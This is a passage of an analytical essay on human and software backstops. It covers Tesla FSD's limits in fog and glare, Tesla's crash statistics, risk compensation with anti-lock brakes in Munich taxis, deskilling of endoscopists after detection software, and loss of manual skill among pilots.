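Eyes and ordinary cameras both need visible light to travel from an object without losing too much contrast. Fog droplets scatter some of that light away and scatter other light towards the viewer, so objects fade into a grey background. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance:

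contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−βd)

Here β measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 50 metres, a dark car keeps 22% of its contrast at 25 metres, 5% at 50 metres and 0.25% at 100 metres.

A more sensitive camera adds relatively little detection distance. If a driver needs 5% contrast to notice the car and a camera needs only 1%, the camera is five times as sensitive but would detect the car at 77 metres instead of 50. Dust has a similar effect. Software can be far better than a person at recognising cars and still stop detecting them at nearly the same distance.

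Glare affects drivers and cameras less equally. Light from a low sun scatters inside a lens or an eye and can obscure the part of the image that matters. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that glare makes driving harder for people too. But a driver can lower a visor or move their head, whereas a car's cameras are fixed. Reuters describes a video in which sunlight reflected from a passenger's watch blinded one of a Tesla's cameras and shut down FSD, presumably without affecting the driver's view. Tesla says that a newer technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates glare problems. Even if that is true, the technique cannot restore contrast that fog has removed before the light reaches the camera.

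The driver still has one advantage in fog, because a person who can't see a stopped car can see the fog and slow down. With a 1.5-second reaction time on a dry road, stopping from 70 mph takes about 100 metres, twice the visibility in the example. Stopping from 43 mph takes 50 metres. The driver therefore has to slow down before the stopped car is visible, which requires paying attention to the conditions. Inattention and poor visibility are separate causes, but inattention can lead to a crash in fog that the driver could have avoided by slowing down.

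Drivers may also be less likely to slow down if they think the software can cope. NHTSA's letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Other statements appear to encourage inattention more directly. When a user asked whether he could text while using one version of FSD, Musk answered yes, depending on the surrounding traffic.

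### A warning with no time to use it

An alert just before impact gives the driver almost no chance to help. The table shows how fast a car travelling at 70 mph would hit a stationary vehicle on a dry road, depending on when the alert sounds and how long the driver takes to begin full braking.

| Alert before impact | Driver brakes after 1.5 s | Driver brakes after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 70 mph | 70 mph |
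| 2 seconds | 59 mph | 70 mph |
| 3 seconds | 26 mph | 70 mph |
| 4 seconds | Stops in time | 46 mph |
| 5 seconds | Stops in time | Stops in time |

(The first column counts the time to impact if nobody brakes.)

Three seconds is not enough for a driver who needs all of it to look up and work out what is wrong. A driver already watching the road may do better, unless fog hides the vehicle. With 50 metres of visibility, a driver travelling at 70 mph could first see it 1.6 seconds before reaching it.

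The alert therefore has to respond to the fog itself, because waiting until the software has lost track of something ahead is too late. It could instead slow the car as visibility falls, giving both the driver and the software more time. But if the software slowed the car for every patch of mist, drivers might ignore its alerts or stop using it.

### What radar and lidar would change

Radar would make the software less vulnerable to the conditions that make it hard for the driver to see. Automotive radar typically uses waves about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Glare doesn't affect them.

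Lidar helps in fewer conditions than radar. It supplies its own light, so it works in darkness and fairly well in low sun. But fog and dust scatter its laser light much as they scatter visible light, because the wavelengths are close. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* claims that low visibility has little effect on either radar or lidar, which is much closer to the truth for radar.

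| | Darkness | Low sun | Fog or dust | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's eyes | Worse | Worse | Much worse | The driver may be looking elsewhere |
| Camera | Worse | Worse | Much worse | The software may not recognise an unusual object |
| Lidar | Unaffected | Slightly worse | Much worse | Dark surfaces return little light |
| Radar | Unaffected | Unaffected | Slightly worse | Coarse detail; stopped cars can resemble bridges or signs |

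Tesla began removing radar from new cars in 2021 and switched it off in older ones. Musk argued that the cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than useful information. He also argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to drive too.

The argument about noise has some merit, because radar helps only if the software can identify which readings to act on. Brown's car drove under a trailer despite having radar, and Ford's BlueCruise cars also had radar but did not brake.

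The comparison with human eyes may show that cameras are enough to drive as well as a person, but it is a weaker argument about backups, because the driver and the cameras both rely on visible light and will tend to fail in the same fog. The value of radar as a backup in a supervised car depends on how often it would let the software detect what the driver can't see.

Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He said that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes. NHTSA considers "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document, relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek assumes that the document shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but its contents are not public and its name doesn't establish that.

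Jalopnik suggests that automatic emergency braking (AEB) might have prevented some of the nine crashes. But in a Tesla without radar, AEB depends on cameras, as the driving software does, so glare or fog can cause the driving software, AEB and the driver to fail at the same time.

### Tesla's case for supervised driving

Tesla answers its critics by arguing that the driver and software should be judged together. In *Article 39*, a submission seeking exemptions from European rules, the company argues that a driver supervising FSD is safer than a driver alone, even if the software isn't perfect. It reports that major collisions were less frequent with FSD than in Teslas that people drove manually with AEB and similar features on, by 69% on arterial roads, 50% on urban collector roads and 40% on local streets.

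The most recent rate available is one major collision per 5.3 million miles, based on 830 collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada (*Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, Drive Tesla Canada). With so many collisions, chance would change that rate by only about 7% either way, but there are doubts about what Tesla counts and what it compares.

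Tesla based its best-known safety claims on a poor comparison. In 2025, its executives said that FSD made a car ten times safer. Reuters found that Tesla had counted crashes of its own cars only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with all US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold.

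Even the threefold figure compared Teslas with an average age of 4.1 years to US vehicles with an average age of 12.8 years, many of which lack automatic emergency braking. It also included miles driven with Autopilot, which people use mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla has since removed Autopilot miles from the figures and now claims a sevenfold advantage, but Reuters reports that the company still uses the mismatched crash definitions.

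Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas avoids most of these problems, because the cars are more alike and the same sensors record the crashes. It also makes the benefit look smaller. Using Tesla's figures from November 2025, Koopman calculated that FSD had a 1.8-fold advantage over Teslas with active safety features, while Tesla claimed a 5.9-fold advantage over the average US driver.

The main remaining problem is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla separates its results by road type but acknowledges that it does not control for weather, lighting, traffic or the difficulty of the situation. Koopman cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which would leave the driver to handle the harder miles.

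As a hypothetical example of how much this could matter, suppose that a Tesla has one major collision per 6 million miles in good visibility and one per million in poor visibility, whether or not FSD is on. If poor visibility accounts for 2% of FSD miles and 15% of manual miles, FSD will appear to reduce collisions by 37% despite having no effect. If nobody used FSD in poor visibility, the apparent reduction would still be only 43%. On these assumptions, selection could explain Tesla's result on local streets but not the 69% reduction on arterial roads. Traffic and other differences could add to the effect, so Tesla's figures don't settle whether FSD improves safety.

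Tesla's count of FSD crashes could leave out some failures in poor visibility. The company counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA requires companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after the system switches off. If FSD handed control to a driver in fog and the driver crashed ten seconds later, Tesla would count it as a manual crash. The number of crashes that happen between five and 30 seconds after FSD switches off is unknown.

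Tesla also reports that AEB activated 74% to 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving. Smoother driving probably explains part of the difference, but AEB activations are a poor measure of danger when AEB and FSD use the same cameras. If glare prevents the cameras from detecting a stopped car, AEB won't activate and the dangerous approach won't appear in the statistics.

The IIHS comparison discussed earlier found no reduction in crashes from partial automation, but it covered different systems, so it doesn't show whether FSD is an exception.

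Tesla has some of the data needed to better estimate how often drivers fail to correct FSD's errors. Reuters reports that screens in Tesla's Utah office displayed the miles between driver interventions, and former employees described videos of drivers taking over at the last second for pedestrians FSD had not recognised. Counting such rescues alongside crashes, separately for clear and poor visibility, would give an estimate for each condition. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make companies disclose mileage, road type and operating conditions. Those disclosures would allow fairer comparisons of crash rates, but the letter did not ask for counts of the errors that drivers had corrected.

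## Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis and detection software in colonoscopy: does a backstop change the person?

Inattention and fog make the driver a weaker backup for software. When software is the backup, the danger is that the driver becomes less careful. A driver who knows the car will brake in an emergency may follow more closely or look at a phone for longer. Researchers call this risk compensation. The argument for software backups assumes this effect is small, because if the software corrects half of a driver's errors but the driver makes twice as many, just as many go uncorrected.

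There is evidence against this assumption. Taxi drivers in Munich seem to have driven less carefully with anti-lock brakes than without them. After Polish doctors began using detection software, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before.

### Better brakes, no fewer accidents

When a driver brakes hard, the wheels can lock (stop turning) and slide, and the driver can't steer while the front wheels are sliding. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) detects that a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second.

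Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, studied ABS when few German cars had it. They were testing risk homeostasis, the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive returns to it. If he was right, better brakes can't reduce accidents in the long run, because they don't change how much risk drivers accept. This theory makes a stronger claim than risk compensation, which may cancel only part of a benefit.

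The researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS, so careful drivers could not choose the safer car. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents, though Wilde says in his book *Target Risk* that the difference was not statistically significant. He also reports that observers riding as passengers saw the ABS drivers turn more sharply, keep to their lane less accurately and get into more near-conflicts with other traffic. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers offset the benefit of ABS, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in some conditions.

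Random assignment makes this better evidence than most comparisons of cars with and without a safety feature. But the researchers observed the driving only after the period in which they counted accidents, so the observations can't show that careless driving caused those accidents.

The total number of accidents may also hide a benefit of ABS. According to Wilde, the ABS taxis had somewhat fewer accidents that were the taxi driver's fault and more that were someone else's. A possible reason is that a car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for the driver behind, who may not have ABS. In crash data from five US states, cars with ABS were about 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind, though the second figure is uncertain. Total accidents could therefore have stayed level even if the ABS drivers had not changed their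 behaviour, although the observations suggest they did.

### What happened to ABS and stability control later

Later research on ABS is mixed. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) again found evidence of compensation among taxi drivers. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead at shorter intervals than taxis without it, but there was less evidence that drivers had adapted to airbags. NHTSA measured the speed of passing cars at several places in Ohio and used their number plates to identify which had ABS. It found no effect on speed on either wet or dry roads, but the study did not compare drivers' attention or randomly assign drivers to cars.

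ABS prevented fewer crashes than track tests had suggested. NHTSA's 2009 long-term evaluation found that ABS reduced total crashes by about 6% in cars but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. It prevented some collisions with other vehicles and pedestrians, but crashes in which the car left the road became more common.

Risk compensation is one possible explanation for this pattern. Another is that drivers use ABS badly but don't take more risks because of it. A car with locked wheels slides more or less straight ahead however far the driver turns the steering wheel, but a car with ABS responds, so a panicked driver can steer it off the road. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women driving ABS cars, and concluded that something about ABS kept many people from benefiting even when they understood it. Younger men may find it easier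 to brake as hard as the system requires.

Electronic stability control is harder to reconcile with risk homeostasis. It compares the driver's steering direction with the car's actual rotation and brakes individual wheels when the car starts to skid. IIHS estimated in 2010 that it reduced the risk of a fatal crash by about a third. If drivers always returned to the same level of risk, a benefit that large should not have lasted.

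ABS is also an imperfect model for AEB because it helps only a driver who is already braking. A driver can exploit ABS deliberately by braking later on a wet road. An alert driver can exploit AEB much less. It usually brakes hard, and only when a crash is imminent, so anyone who relied on it to stop at traffic lights would have uncomfortable stops and would sometimes hit the car in front.

Inattention is the more plausible way for drivers to compensate for automatic emergency braking (AEB), but crash statistics don't directly show whether it happens. The roughly 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes already includes the effect of any change in how people drive. To detect such a change, researchers would have to measure following distances and where drivers look in otherwise similar cars with and without AEB.

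Crashes that AEB rarely prevents could provide an indirect check. A driver who looks at a phone more often because of AEB will also drift out of the lane and run red lights more often. If the resulting crashes increased among cars with AEB, after allowing for their other safety features, that would be a sign of compensation.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video and marks anything that resembles a growth. The software backs up the doctor, as AEB backs up a driver, by pointing out what the doctor may have overlooked.

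Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre, while doctors got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

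Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk said the result surprised him and suggested that overreliance was partly to blame (Rogelberg, 2025).

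The study was observational, and the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, the only kind in the study, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled as before. The researchers could adjust for some differences between patients, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

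Results from the days with software leave this possibility open. On those days doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without software a few months earlier, although chance could explain the difference. Detection would fall both with and without software if the patients were healthier, or if the doctors had become worse at searching and the software made up for only part of the loss.

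Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate at the centre with the highest initial rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the rate at the centre with the lowest fell by less than a percentage point. Regression can explain why rates fell most at the best centres, but it does not explain the overall fall well, because the researchers did not choose the first period for its high detection rate.

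The study found no sign that doctors became worse at finding the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. But such growths were rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

Three months also seems a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. Reduced effort or a changed way of searching would fit the timing better. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter of the same title, suggest that doctors may redirect their attention to tasks the software doesn't do, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. They recommend regular practice with the software switched off. In an accompanying reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

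### Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere

A prospective trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without software, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, whereas the Polish study counted those with an adenoma of any size.

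| Doctors | Before software | With software | Without software, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, the less experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well in the last phase as in the first. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower in the last phase, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower odds lies outside that range, though the two studies measured different things.

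Pedersen and colleagues also point out that doctors in Poland alternated between days with and without the software, while those in Norway had stopped using it by the last phase. Both results could be right if doctors search less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone. The Polish design is the closer match for AEB, because most drivers keep the system. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it.

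In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), doctors at one Japanese centre worked both with and without software, as in Poland, but for three years. Detection without software did not decline. Doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas got better, perhaps partly because they had three more years of practice. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the software.

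*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same Japanese study, points out, however, that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software as with it. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with tiny growths that matter less. If so, the backstop would change how doctors behave during the procedure itself, and a rising count of adenomas would conceal the harm. The researchers matched the patients statistically but did not randomise them, so the groups may still have differed in undetected ways.

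For patients treated with the software, the combined performance of doctor and software is what matters. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on the largest study of this, which covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Where hospitals installed detection software, the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while at other hospitals it fell slightly. Any loss of attention was therefore smaller than the software's contribution, at least for adenomas. An editorial accompanying the study warned that the software could hide trainees' poor skills until somebody took it away.

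The Polish study is thus a reason for concern, but it does not establish that software backstops make people worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, similarly classes evidence of this kind as an early signal because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

### Constant help and rare help

Detection software may change people more than AEB does because they see it work more often. AEB may not brake for years, but an endoscopist can see the software mark growths in procedure after procedure, and may begin to wait for the marks instead of searching.

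Some evidence fits this idea. Taxi drivers adapted more to ABS, which they could feel whenever they braked hard, than to airbags, which most drivers never see inflate. A 2006 review by the Belgian road-safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid includes the researcher James Hedlund's index for judging when people are likely to compensate. The criteria include whether people notice the safety measure and whether it affects them in use.

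But this remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies varied how often the same aid intervened. ABS also differs from airbags in that it can prevent a crash, while an airbag only makes one less harmful. And drivers can rely on AEB without having experienced it, because advertisements and salespeople tell them that the car will brake for them. A driver who has never seen the system work may overestimate it, having never seen it fail. AEB's collision warnings sound more often than it brakes, so some drivers may come to treat them as a signal to look up.

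Researchers could test whether frequent help causes reliance by giving otherwise identical cars early or late collision warnings. If it does, drivers who receive early warnings should gradually look away more than those who receive late ones.

### The skill that supervision takes away

When software is primary, drivers may get worse for a more basic reason, which is that they no longer practise the task. Bainbridge made this argument about operators of industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave them the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators then have to take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. But without practice, they lose manual skill and the ability to recall quickly how the system works. Bainbridge also warned that early automated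 plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to take over.

Pilots provide some of the best measurements. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. Long-haul pilots use a lot of automation but also make fewer landings, so the result shows the effect of lost practice more clearly than that of automation itself.

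Other skills may fade faster than handling. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A supervising driver needs similar skills, because in an emergency it is usually harder to recognise what is happening than to press the brake pedal.

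How far this applies to drivers is uncertain. In the field trials, people borrowed cars with partial automation for about four weeks, which was long enough to observe their attention slipping but probably too short to measure lost skill. Someone who uses the software only on motorways still practises in town. But most drivers never take another test after getting a licence, whereas airline pilots have to pass regular simulator checks. A new driver who lets software handle nearly every trip would be the clearest case of Bainbridge's later generation of operators.

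A driver with AEB still gets almost all of this practice, because AEB takes over only for the last second or two of a rare emergency. So lost skill is mainly an objection to having people supervise software, while risk compensation applies to both arrangements.

### How much worse the driver would have to become

The benefit of a backstop disappears when the person's errors increase enough to cancel it. If the driver's error rate rises by a factor k and the backstop misses a share m of those errors, the number of crashes changes by a factor of k × m. The break-even point is therefore

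k = 1 ÷ m

A backstop that halves crashes has an m of 0.5 and a k of 2, so the driver would have to make twice as many errors to cancel the benefit. The next table applies the formula to miss rates given earlier.

| Backstop | Conditional miss rate | Increase in errors that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS in the F-16, on the Air Force's estimate | 2% | 50 times as many |
| AEB, front-to-rear crashes | 51% | About twice as many |
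| Pedestrian AEB, injury crashes | 91.5% | About 9% more |

The more errors a backstop catches, the more careless people would have to become to cancel its benefit. The two AEB rates come from real crashes, so they already include the effect of any extra carelessness AEB has caused. Drivers who already have AEB would have to make twice as many errors as they do now to cancel its benefit in front-to-rear crashes.

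The Polish study gives a sense of how much people might change, if the software caused the whole decline. Suppose that 40% of the patients in both periods had an adenoma. The doctors would then have missed 29% of those patients before the software arrived and 44% afterwards, an increase of about half. If only 34% of patients had an adenoma, the miss rate would have roughly doubled.

For a driver, doubling is the break-even point only if the extra errors are confined to crashes that the backstop can prevent. Inattention is unlikely to cause only those crashes. Suppose that front-to-rear crashes make up 30 of every 100 crashes a group of drivers would cause, and that AEB halves those 30 but doesn't affect the other 70. The total falls to 85. If the drivers then made 18% more errors of every kind, the total would return to about 100, with 18 front-to-rear crashes and 82 that AEB can't prevent.
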